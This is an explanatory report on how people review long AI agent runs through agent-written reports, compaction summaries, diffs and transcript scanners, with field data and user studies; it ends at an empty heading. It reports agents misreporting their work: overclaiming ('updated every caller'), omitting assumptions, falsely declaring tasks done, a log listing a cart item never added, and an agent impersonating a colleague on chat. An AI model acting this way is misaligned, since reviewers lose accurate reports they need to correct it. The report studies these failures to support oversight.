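# Agent-written summaries and diffs for reviewing long AI agent runs

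## Long agent runs and the cost of checking them

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next one, until the task ends or a person stops it. Agents write software, search the web and operate other programs, and one run can include hundreds or thousands of actions before anybody looks at the outcome. Reading the full record can take longer than doing the task. One remedy is for the agent to summarize its run, so that a reviewer can read the summary and a list of the changes instead. How well this works, and whether it still works as runs get longer, depends on what a run contains and what the reviewer has to do with it.

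### What a run leaves behind

A step is one action and its result. A trajectory is the complete record of a run, with every message, tool call (a request the agent sends to another program) and result in order.

A coding agent might be asked to change how an appointment-booking service stores dates, from text in local time to a single unambiguous format in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Over 200 steps, it might search the code, read files, rewrite the part that accesses the database, edit the places that read or write dates, run the tests, fix what broke and run them again. The trajectory records all of these steps, including the dead ends.

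Most of those steps change nothing that outlasts the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. The log records 201 events and 98 agent actions over 22 minutes. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, altered anything outside the agent, so a reviewer who knew of them would know most of what mattered.

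The date change also has a few such points. Around step 74, the agent finds that old appointments have no time zone and treats them all as head-office time, although the company has clinics in two zones. This is a consequential decision, meaning a choice by the agent that affects whether the result serves the user's goal.

At the end of the run, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that somebody reviews before the team merges it into the project. The pull request's description is the agent's work report, its own written account of what it did and achieved. During the run, the agent may also have written progress notes that it, another agent or a person can use to pick up the work. The reviewer also gets a diff, a list of what changed between two states of a set of files, in this case 31 files. A program, rather than the model, generates the diff. A structured diff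 regroups or annotates the same changes by purpose, behaviour or risk, so the reviewer might see the database change first and twenty near-identical edits as a single item.

Suppose the work report reads: "Moved all date storage to UTC and updated every caller. All tests pass." Leaving out the assumption about old appointments is an omission, because the reviewer needed to know it. "Updated every caller" is an overclaim, a statement that work was done which the trajectory contradicts. At step 112 the agent found 14 places that use dates, but it edited only 13, and the billing export still expects the old format. Overclaims are one kind of unfaithful claim, which is any statement in a work report that the trajectory contradicts or does not support. Another example would be a sentence saying the new format was chosen to meet the needs of the mobile app, if nothing in the run had touched the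 mobile app.

"All tests pass" is true, but no test covers an appointment close to midnight, and some of those now fall on the wrong day. An error like this, which the available tests and checks do not reveal, is a silent defect. An evidence link is a pointer from a statement to the exact step, output or file that supports it. In the billing export, a link from "every caller" to step 112 would have led the reviewer to the list of 14, which exposes the gap. Approving the pull request because the report reads well, without looking at that list, is overreliance.

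### What a reviewer does at a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point at which a person reviews the work so far and accepts, corrects or stops it. This review has four parts, and no single kind of help works for all of them.

The reviewer first has to regain context. If she set the task on Monday and reviews the result on Wednesday, after other work, she has to recall why the team wanted UTC and what it had agreed about old records. She then reads the report, the diff and perhaps parts of the trajectory. As runs get longer, reading everything soon becomes impractical. Wang and colleagues excluded seven trajectories of more than 200,000 characters from their study because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass", and they cite runs of a simulated vending business that exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

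After reading the report, the reviewer still has to check its claims against other evidence, by running the tests herself, opening the billing export or going back to step 112. A shorter report saves reading time but helps with checking only if it also shows her where to look. She then has to decide whether to trust the work. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that the hard part of software engineering is now "deciding whether to trust" code rather than writing it. He adds that the problem differs from case to case, since a solo developer with no users can approve a change with little scrutiny when a team with a ten-year-old application cannot.

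The per-checkpoint review cost includes both the reviewer's time at one checkpoint and the errors the reviewer misses there. It includes missed errors because a reviewer can always save time by looking less carefully. The cost is flat if neither grows with n, the number of steps since the last checkpoint. For example, if a team spends ten minutes reviewing a run of 50 steps and ten minutes reviewing a run of 500, but misses one error in the first and four in the second, its cost is not flat.

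The half of the definition about errors is harder to satisfy, because mistakes tend to start long before they show. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems (several agents working together) back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, which would be step 36 in the date change, and the median distance from the fault to the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the failed runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure. These figures need some care because a language model annotated the runs, with one instance per trajectory, the sample contains only failures, and most of the runs were short, with medians of 9 and 33 steps in the two groups that supplied nearly all of them. Human annotators had separately marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and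 in 37 of these the model placed the origin earlier. If longer runs behave the same way, a person who looks only at the end sees the symptom and has to work back a long way to find the cause.

### Review as a limit on output

Most field evidence on review comes from software firms, because they usually check work at the pull request and their systems record each one. *Queue & AI* (2026) illustrates the expected effects with an imagined company that adopts an AI coding assistant. The first quarterly figures look good, but six months later review queues are longer, there are more requests for bug fixes, and senior engineers spend more of their time reading and correcting code that looked fine at first glance.

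Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found much of this pattern in real data. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), they used records from Jellyfish, an analytics platform for engineering teams, covering 300 million work events and more than 700,000 employees at over 700 firms between 2021 and March 2026. As TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes it, they compared the same measures before and after adoption in firms that adopted the tools at different times, which helps separate the effect of the tools from trends common to all firms.

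After firms brought in agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which firms completed features, as logged in tools such as Jira, showed no statistically significant change. Review comes between writing code and completing a feature. According to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, or 3.45 days, which implies an earlier average of about a week. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, comments per request rose by 35%, and the proportion of employees who review code grew by 14%.

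The 49% is calendar time, which combines hours in a queue with minutes of reading, so it does not measure the growth in a reviewer's effort per checkpoint. The rise in comments and returned requests is better evidence of effort, because a longer queue alone would produce neither. According to Infobae, Chen and Stratton warn that adoption is recent and many firms are still working out how to use agents, and they expect the bottleneck to shrink if better code needs less manual review, though their data do not yet show that happening.

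Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School found a similar narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Their figures for agents that edit code alongside the developer, as reported in Kim's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, are 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more software releases. Kim also cites a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, 85% of whom agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. The survey measures only opinion, and GitLab has an interest in the answer because it sells a platform for managing that whole process.

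Output grew at one company despite the review queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the firm paid for AI tools without a spending cap. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had doubled, though some of the increase was a company-wide trend. The paper's main estimate, based on comparisons between colleagues in the same months, is that AI use was associated with a 1.46-fold increase. The researchers are more confident in the direction of this estimate than in its size.

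Total volume grew 3.1-fold and the pool of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The firm absorbed it as follows.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
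| Share of all pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after controlling for size.

Quality held up by the available measures. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. Output doubled, but they do not conclude that it did so without a loss of quality. A merge rate means little once the checks before merging have become more lenient, the revert share shrinks automatically as the total number of pull requests grows, and both measures miss defects and incidents that never lead to a revert. In terms of the cost defined above,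 the firm cut human time at many checkpoints, at some to zero, and nobody counted the missed errors. The result is equally compatible with a flat cost and a growing one that has yet to surface.

The two studies need not conflict, because one counts finished features across hundreds of firms and the other counts pull requests at a single firm that suited AI tools unusually well. The firms also differed in how much review they had automated. In Chen and Stratton's sample, AI tools wrote only 23% of review comments. Both studies establish that human review has become scarce, but neither reports how many steps the agents took between checkpoints, so it remains unclear whether a longer run makes each review take more work.

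Some in the industry deny that review is the bottleneck. Octopus Deploy's *Code review isn't your bottleneck, even with AI* bases its case on a single observation, that 92% of teams release changes in batches. It infers that approved changes are piling up after review because a later stage is slower. Octopus Deploy sells software for that later stage, but the argument has some merit, since release approvals and compliance checks delayed software long before agents were in use. A backlog of approved changes shows that releasing is slow, but review may be slow too, and doubling reviewers' workload burdens a firm whichever stage is slowest. O'Reilly reports that Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, said in a June 2026 talk that verification, code review and security had replaced coding as her team's bottlenecks.

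### Reviewing the account instead of the run

Condensed accounts are an attempt to relieve this pressure without giving up human review. The most ambitious argument for them is that the length of a run mostly reflects searching, retries and dead ends, which a reviewer does not need to see to judge the result. She needs the consequential decisions, the changes, and evidence that the changes work, and how much of this there is depends far more on the task than on the number of steps. Having just done the work, the agent can supply the context that would otherwise take her longest to recover. A program produces the diff, which covers every changed line in the files, so a mistake in the work report cannot hide a change. Evidence links keep checking quick, since following one takes no longer in a trajectory of 2,000 steps than in one of 200. If all of this holds, both parts of the reviewing effort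 stay the same as runs get longer. The reviewer of the date change would find the assumption about time zones, the forgotten billing export and the missing midnight test in the same fifteen minutes, however long the agent had taken.

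## How summaries, progress notes and diffs are made

When an agent writes a summary of a long run, it usually no longer has the whole run available, although the case for reviewing summaries depends on the agent having all of it. The work report, the progress notes, the diff and the account that a separate program compiles from the log are each made from different material, which largely determines what a reviewer can learn from them.

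### The work report

At the end of the run, the agent writes its work report from its context, the text that the model receives as input each time it chooses an action. At first the context holds the user's instructions and every step so far. But each step adds a tool call and its output, and the model can take in only a fixed amount of text at once, called the context window. Tool output fills it fastest. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in a coding agent's average turn.

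The software that runs the agent, which developers call a harness, therefore removes or condenses old material before the window fills. By step 200 of the date change, the context might contain the original request, a one-page summary of the first 150 steps and the last 50 steps in full. Suppose the summary includes "existing appointments converted to UTC" but leaves out that the agent treated them all as head-office time. The agent then cannot report that assumption unless it goes back to the code or the log, even if the prompt insists on a complete report. The summary could also reduce the list of 14 places from step 112 to "update callers". If a later step marked that item as done, "updated every caller" would match the agent's notes and still be false.

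Besides leaving things out, agents can overrate their own work. In an engineering post on long-running coding, Anthropic described agents that confidently praised work a person would have found mediocre, especially in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, adds that agents sometimes stop partway through a task with several parts, and suggests a loop that restarts the agent whenever it claims to have finished and asks whether it really has, for up to 20 rounds in the example. The agent then admits that work remains and continues. If asking again changes the answer, the first claim was weak evidence that the task was complete. Both accounts come from people at Anthropic working with its Claude models, and neither gives a rate for these failures.

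One advantage of the work report is that the agent writes it for the reviewer, in ordinary language, and can explain what it was trying to do. But without evidence links, the reviewer can't tell from the prose where each statement came from. "All tests pass" reads the same whether the agent ran the tests at step 198 or copied the phrase from a summary of step 140, which came before its last edits.

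### Progress notes and compaction

The agent's notes from the middle of the run are mainly for its own use. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes three ways to keep a long run within the model's context window. Compaction replaces the history with a model-written summary. Tool-result clearing deletes old tool output and leaves a short placeholder, so the context still shows that the agent made the call. Memory consists of notes the agent saves to files outside the window and reads back later. By default, Anthropic's service starts compaction at 150,000 tokens and clearing at 100,000, while the model decides when to write to memory.

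*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how Claude Code compacts its message history. Compaction starts when the estimated token count comes within 13,000 of the usable context window. Claude Code replaces images with markers, groups the messages by exchange with the model and has a model write the summary. It then inserts a message that separates the old history from the summary, and the agent continues from there.

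The prompt strongly affects what a summary keeps. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces a prompt that requires headings for decisions, open to-dos, constraints, pending user requests and exact identifiers such as file paths and dates. It also tells the model to merge any earlier summary with the new messages and remove outdated details. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025) includes a sample customer support prompt with a 200-word limit, which asks for the steps tried and their results. The prompt tells the model to mark uncertain facts as unverified because, according to OpenAI, a false statement in a summary can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

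These headings suit an agent that has to continue the work. A reviewer would look under "Decisions" for the time-zone assumption and find it only if the model had recognised it as a decision when it wrote the summary. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a framework for personal agents, describes compaction as keeping constraints, open decisions and finished tasks while discarding the exploration behind them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that a summary can also keep a decision but lose the tool output that supported it. The reviewer would then learn that the agent chose head-office time, but not that it had seen records from two zones.

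*KVMem* (2026) shows with a short formal argument that some loss is unavoidable. Let H be the full history and C(H) its compacted form. Because compaction discards information, two different histories, H₁ and H₂, can have the same compacted form, C(H₁) = C(H₂), and a reader then can't tell from the summary which one took place. In the date change, for example, the agent might ask a manager which time zone the old records used, or it might guess. Both histories could compact to "old appointments use head-office time".

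*You don't need long context* (2026) makes the same point with coin tosses. An agent must keep track of a growing series of tosses in a summary of fixed length. A summary of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ histories, while n tosses have 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so once n exceeds b, some histories must share the same summary. If the agent later has to give the result of a particular toss, it will eventually fail.

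In *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the agent commits to a summary before it knows what question will come later, so it cannot choose the contents to suit that question. At a checkpoint, the later question is the reviewer's, and the summary may not answer it. The paper also notes that the widely used coding agents Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor build each new summary on the previous one, so further compaction can only discard more information.

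None of this necessarily stops the agent from finishing its task. *You don't need long context* finds that agents can complete long tasks without the entire history in their context. To finish the date change, the agent needs the current state of the code and a list of what remains, but the reviewer needs to know what the agent assumed along the way.

The full history may also survive outside the context. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another study of coding agents' source code, describes one agent that marks old events as condensed but never alters the log. Where a harness does this, compaction limits what the agent can put in its report but not what a reviewer can look up. *SemaClaw* warns that where it does not, errors in the summary are silent, build on one another and cannot be undone. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, was the only system in the *Inside the Scaffold* study that checked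 its own summaries, by asking the model after each one whether critical information was missing.

### Summaries against masking

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether written summaries, which cost money and can introduce errors, work better than deleting old tool output. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that decide whether a fix works. They ran five configurations of 2025 models in one harness, SWE-agent, with a limit of 250 turns. The raw agent kept its entire history. Under masking, a program replaced tool output more than ten turns old with a placeholder and kept the agent's reasoning and actions. Under summarising, a model condensed 21 turns at a time into a running summary and left the latest ten turns unchanged.

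The table gives the share of problems solved, with the average cost per problem in US dollars in brackets. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at greater length before acting.

| Model | Raw agent | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% (1.12) | 15.0% (0.55) | 16.0% (0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% (0.51) | 24.6% (0.46) | 24.8% (0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% (1.29) | 54.8% (0.61) | 53.8% (0.64) |
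| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% (0.41) | 35.6% (0.18) | 36.0% (0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% (0.56) | 36.4% (0.24) | 31.4% (0.25) |

Each method cut the cost by roughly half in four of the five configurations. Agents did not reliably solve more problems with summaries than with masking by placeholders, and most differences in the share solved were not statistically significant. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, where both methods did significantly worse than the raw agent. The share solved fell by nine percentage points with summaries and by four with masking.

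Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with its full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. If they are right, the same summaries could also hide those signs from a reviewer. But they did not test this explanation separately, and with Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the runs instead, by 13%.

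Combining the two methods worked best. On a sample of 50 problems, an agent that masked old output first and summarised only much later cost 7% less than one that only masked and 11% less than one that only summarised. The experiment measured solved problems and cost, so it gives no direct evidence on what a person could learn from the remaining text. Coding agents also produce unusually long tool output, which favours masking.

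The two methods would leave different gaps in the record of the date change. Masking would keep the agent's reasoning at step 74, including the assumption if the agent wrote it down, but delete the list of 14 places that the search returned at step 112. A summary might keep both, one or neither, depending on what the model treated as important when it wrote the summary.

In all of these runs, a fixed rule decided when to summarise. *Self-Sum* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) instead trained small models to choose when to summarise. The larger model completed 91.9% of a set of simulated household tasks, against 89.8% for a method that summarised every three steps. The training rewarded a summary only if the agent went on to complete the task. This reward favours summaries that help the agent finish, whether or not a person could follow them.

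### Progress files and commits

Agents also write notes deliberately, and these are easier for a person to use. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares a long project to shift work in which each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. A first agent creates a progress file, a setup script and an initial commit. It also lists the required features, more than 200 for a copy of the claude.ai website, all marked as failing. Each later session makes some progress and leaves an update for the next. Anthropic added the feature list partly because later sessions had seen that much of the work existed and declared the job done.

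Mishra-Sharma recommends that the progress file cover the current status, completed tasks, known limitations, accuracy at key points, and failed approaches and why they failed. In one sample entry, the agent tries a method for solving equations, finds that it does not suit the problem and switches to another. Without such entries, later sessions repeat failed approaches. The entries also help reviewers, who could not learn about these failures from the finished files.

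The same guidance tells the agent to commit its work after every meaningful unit and to run the tests before each commit. Mishra-Sharma used this method for several days while an agent wrote software to model light left over from the early universe. Mishra-Sharma checked progress on a phone, likened the commit history to a colleague's lab notes and learned a surprising amount of physics from it. This is one person's experience, but it shows that notes can help a reviewer who is not an expert. However, for a while the agent tested its code at only one set of parameter values, so a record of passing tests would have given the reviewer more confidence than the work deserved.

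A progress file matters most in a context reset, when the harness clears the context completely and starts a new agent. The new agent has only the previous agent's handoff notes and the project files to work from, and a reviewer can read both. Anthropic needed resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish work too early as its context window filled. This tendency largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. Reviewers may lose the handoff files in such a change, because developers write them to help the model and may drop them once the model no longer needs them.

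### The diff

Git, which most software teams use to track changes, makes a diff by comparing the files from before and after the run line by line. The diff lists the removed and added lines, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. Applying the diff to the old files reproduces the new ones exactly. If the agent committed its work in stages, the reviewer can also get a diff for each stage, although the agent writes the message describing that stage.

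A diff is this precise only about changes to files. An agent that tries three approaches and keeps the third can produce the same diff as one that starts with the third. The diff does not record which tests the agent ran, why it chose one design over another or what it did in other systems. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" on a company chat system, for example, changed no project file by doing so. If the booking agent had already converted the live database, the diff would contain the conversion script but no sign that the agent had run it.

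A diff also leaves out things that should have changed but did not. The billing export is not among the 31 files, so the reviewer has to think of it herself. The time-zone assumption is in the diff, as a line of code that applies the head-office zone to old records. A reviewer who knows the company has clinics in two zones may spot it, if she is still reading carefully when she reaches that file.

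Structured diffs are meant to help with this last problem. A program can recognise a renamed file or a moved block by comparing the text, but sorting changes by purpose or risk takes more judgement, and a model often does it. The changed lines remain exact, but the model's labels may be wrong. Presenting twenty near-identical edits as one item saves time if they really are alike. If one converts to local time instead of UTC, the label makes the reviewer less likely to notice. A program could check each group and list any edits that don't follow the same pattern.

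Devin Review, which Cognition released in January 2026, groups related changes, puts them in a sensible reading order and identifies code that has only moved. Other products attach evidence from the run. At its launch in May 2025, OpenAI's Codex cloud agent cited terminal logs and test output to support its account of its work. Google's Antigravity, a programming environment released in November 2025, has agents produce plans, screenshots and browser recordings for the user to inspect. Researchers have also tried listing the requirements and assumptions behind a change.

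Test results and screenshots show what happened when the agent ran the program, which the diff doesn't. But each covers only the case the agent tried. A screenshot of a 2 p.m. appointment looks right even if appointments near midnight appear on the wrong day. The agent also often chooses which screens to capture and which tests to add, so this evidence tends to miss whatever the agent overlooked or misunderstood about the task.

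### Accounts from a separate process

The agent's memory matters much less if another program reads the complete trajectory after the run and compiles the account. Automated Information Triage (AIT), the subject of a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, does this for experts who evaluate agents. ICML's *From Scores to Process Evidence* outlines the method. Experts first agree on the claim the evaluation should support, the criteria for success, the milestones, the relevant output files and the rubrics for review. Programs called transcript scanners then search the record of the run. Further stages analyse the agent's output files and use language models as judges. The reviewer receives key decision points, a narrative of the run, signals about how the work proceeded and evidence with links to its source.

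The abstract gives no results. It leaves open whether the signals are valid, whether they carry over to other tasks and at what point helping a reviewer becomes automated judgement. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail a tool with a very similar design, from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. Transect numbers the agent's outputs in order and places all other information on that timeline. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use, compactions and messages from the human operator, without using a language model. Judged scanners use a model to classify what the agent was doing. The user defines the categories in advance for a whole family of similar evaluations, and each label in the report links to its source in the transcript.

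Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated it on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls, launched 79 sub-agents to do parts of the work, went through eight compactions and generated almost 13 million tokens. A judge model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs, marking only two as "hypothesising" and 56 as "reflecting". Reviewing and writing the manuscript used about three quarters of the tokens spent on new work.

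A reader of the finished paper could not have known this. Pilditch and colleagues also checked its 46 references against three public registries. They verified 20 and found matching titles for another eight, which left 18 unconfirmed. Only four of the 69 references in a human-written paper on the same question remained unconfirmed. Reviewers can start with the references that have no match, though a missing match does not prove that a reference is false.

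These accounts have weaknesses too. The judge model labelled every output five times and gave the same research label each time in 82% of cases. This figure measures consistency, and Pilditch and colleagues had no human labels to check the model's accuracy. They also acknowledge that the scanner may have missed some hypothesising because it gave each output only one main label. The labels for sub-agents were based on their instructions, which may differ from what they did. The tool could not classify the reason agents had opened one another's files in 558 of 922 cases.

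*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that scanners broadly agreed with human graders, but that performance varied widely between scanners and between models. One scanner, which looked for tool failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, could barely tell problem runs from others.

A separate process can also examine the product instead of the record. Anthropic built an evaluator agent that clicked through a finished application like a user, checked its database and graded it against criteria agreed with the coding agent beforehand. One stage of the work had 27 criteria. In early runs the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Making it strict enough took several rounds of adjustment, but the developer found this much easier than making the coding agent critical of its own work. Such an evaluator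 might have caught the midnight error in the date change if its criteria had included booking a late appointment.

### The date change in each account

In the date change, the reviewer needs to find the time-zone assumption at step 74, the billing export that the agent missed after step 112, and the untested appointments near midnight. The table applies each type of account to this run. It lists plain and structured diffs separately because the labels in a structured diff add another source of error.

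| Account | Writer and material | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work report | The agent, from what remains in its context at the end | The aim, the move to UTC and the claim that all tests pass | The time-zone assumption, the missed billing export and the basis for each claim |
| Progress notes | The agent or a summarising model, from the context at that point in the run | Failed attempts and perhaps the list of 14 places; the assumption, if the writer recognised it as a decision | Much of the tool output behind the notes, and whatever happened after the last update |
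| Diff | A program, from the files before and after | Every changed line in 31 files, including the one that applies head-office time | The unchanged billing export, failed attempts, test runs, reasons and any change to the live database |
| Structured diff with test results | A program and often a model, from the diff and test logs | The database change first, similar edits as one item and the tests that ran | The billing export, the midnight error and any unusual edit inside a group |
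| Separate account | Scanners and judge models, from the complete trajectory | Steps 74 and 112 with links, if the categories cover them | Actions that the log did not capture, events that fit no category and the midnight error |

The surest way to find the missed billing export is to compare the list from step 112 with the diff. A short program could do this and report the place the agent never edited, without a model's judgement. The midnight error is harder to find because no step in the run produced evidence of it. Somebody has to book an appointment for 11:30 p.m. and check which day it appears on.

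## How much time condensed accounts save reviewers

To show that a condensed account saves time, researchers have to give some reviewers the account and others the ordinary record of the run, then compare how long each group takes and how many verdicts it gets right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) did this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser for its user. The paper reports three studies of twelve people each, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents. Only the third study timed reviewers with and without the condensed account, but the first two helped determine what it contained.

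### What reviewers miss in a full trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order, save every tuna appetizer from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Magentic-UI showed a text trace of every action, with a short summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots and a live view of the browser. Participants could also change the agent's plan or take over the browser, so the results measure the combined performance of the person and the agent.

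Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe files and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart held two.

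The information needed to catch most of these errors was on the screen, and the trace already had summaries. But participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer, opening the trace only if something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent had left the aquarium's official website but trusted the result anyway. The study shows that reviewers needed a better account, but it did not compare review times or show how long the existing account took to review.

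### Three formats for a summary

For the second study, the researchers summarised finished runs by hand, each in one of three formats. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation format explained the answer in prose, with underlined phrases that linked to the supporting screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For the date change, the requirements would include storing every date in UTC, and the assumptions would include that old appointments were in the head-office time zone.

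Eight of the twelve participants had taken part in the first study. Participants imagined returning to a task they had set earlier and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. Each format came with three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct one. The full trace was always available.

| Format | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
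| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants caught the most errors with the specification, but it also took them the longest. They opened the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation format. Some complained that the specification listed facts without the process that had produced them, so they went back to the trace to connect the two. This extra checking may partly explain why they caught more errors. With the flowchart, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart can make a sequence of steps look sensible even when one of them contains a mistake.

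These figures are too weak to rank the formats. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each format also had its own tasks, so a harder set could explain some of the difference. The citation format took 294 seconds on average for wrong answers and 574 for the correct one, a gap probably due more to the tasks than to the format. The times include thinking aloud and typing a reason. Because nobody reviewed the same tasks with the plain trace alone, the study doesn't show whether any format saved time.

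Participants' preferences suggest the same trade-off between ease and thoroughness. On average, they ranked the original Magentic-UI interface last in overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the designs for checking an answer put it first because of its detail. The specification ranked first in overall preference and second for checking.

### The controlled comparison

The third study combined the best parts of the three formats in one interface. Twelve new participants each reviewed eight finished runs by an agent using GPT-5, four with the Magentic-UI trace and four with the new interface, in a balanced order. Two answers in each set of four were wrong. The new interface kept the whole trace and added a short summary, a list of requirements and a list of assumptions. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark those whose status was unknown, and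 a red cross those that something contradicted. Clicking an item scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot.

Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task and could use the web freely. Timing stopped when they gave their verdict, and they then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The table reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the two interfaces in standard deviations, with its 95% confidence interval. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are conventionally considered small, medium and large effects.

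| Measure | Trace only | New interface | Effect and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, all verdicts | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, wrong answers rejected | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Time, wrong answers accepted | 252 s | 234 s | −0.20 (−1.12 to 0.67) |
| Time, correct answers accepted | 208 s | 211 s | 0.03 (−0.56 to 0.63) |
| Share of verdicts that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
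| Confidence, all verdicts | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence, wrong answers accepted | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The largest time saving, from 271 to 230 seconds, applies only to participants who recognised that an answer was wrong. Over all verdicts, the saving was 12 seconds, or about 5%. The comparison within the smaller group is also less reliable, because the new interface may have changed which participants recognised wrong answers and on which tasks. The intervals for both savings include zero, so the data are compatible with no saving or a considerable one. The five-minute limit may also have narrowed the difference by discouraging long reviews.

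Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain came from two correct answers that participants rejected when they had only the trace. Reviewers also spent slightly less time per checkpoint.

The rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer is the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does so, based on 11 judgments with each interface. It is still the most worrying result for a designer, because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong verdict has little reason to look again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. One participant accepted a result because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed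 an error elsewhere. Another participant could check individual facts but could not tell whether the agent's search had been complete.

The researchers made the lists and highlights by hand, following the agent's account even where it was false. If the trace claimed that the agent had met a requirement, they gave it a green tick. A specification made this way for the date change would show a tick next to "update every caller", linked to the agent's edits, and nothing would draw attention to the billing export. This is realistic in one respect, because a summary written by the agent would repeat its mistakes. But an automatic system might select and highlight evidence less carefully than a person did, so a working product could save less time or mislead people in additional ways.

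*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on the text agents write about their own work, interprets the three studies the same way, as showing a gain in confidence more than in accuracy. This is harder to judge because participants had web access and many redid the task themselves instead of relying on either interface, which may have evened out the results. Some said they would not do this in everyday use, especially when little was at stake. Reviewers who check less themselves would depend more on the account, and the study doesn't show whether that would make a good account more useful or a misleading one more harmful.

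### Faster lookup in the same record

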